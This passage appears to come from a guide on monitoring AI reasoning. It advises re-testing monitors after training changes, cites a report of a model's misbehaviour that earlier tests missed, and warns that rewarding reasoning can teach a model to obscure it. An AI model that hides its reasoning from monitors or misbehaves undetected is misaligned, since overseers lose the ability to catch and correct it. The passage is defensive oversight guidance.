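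The monitor needs to be tested again after every training run and after any change in tasks or reasoning settings. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a new model that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and later tested a new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The model doesn't always misbehave again in a replay, so someone has to label each new run before counting the lack of an alarm as a miss.

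Developers should keep the monitor's score out of training and model selection, even if it comes from comparing reasoning chains instead of answers. Smith and colleagues warn that rewarding a model based on its reasoning may teach it to obscure that reasoning.
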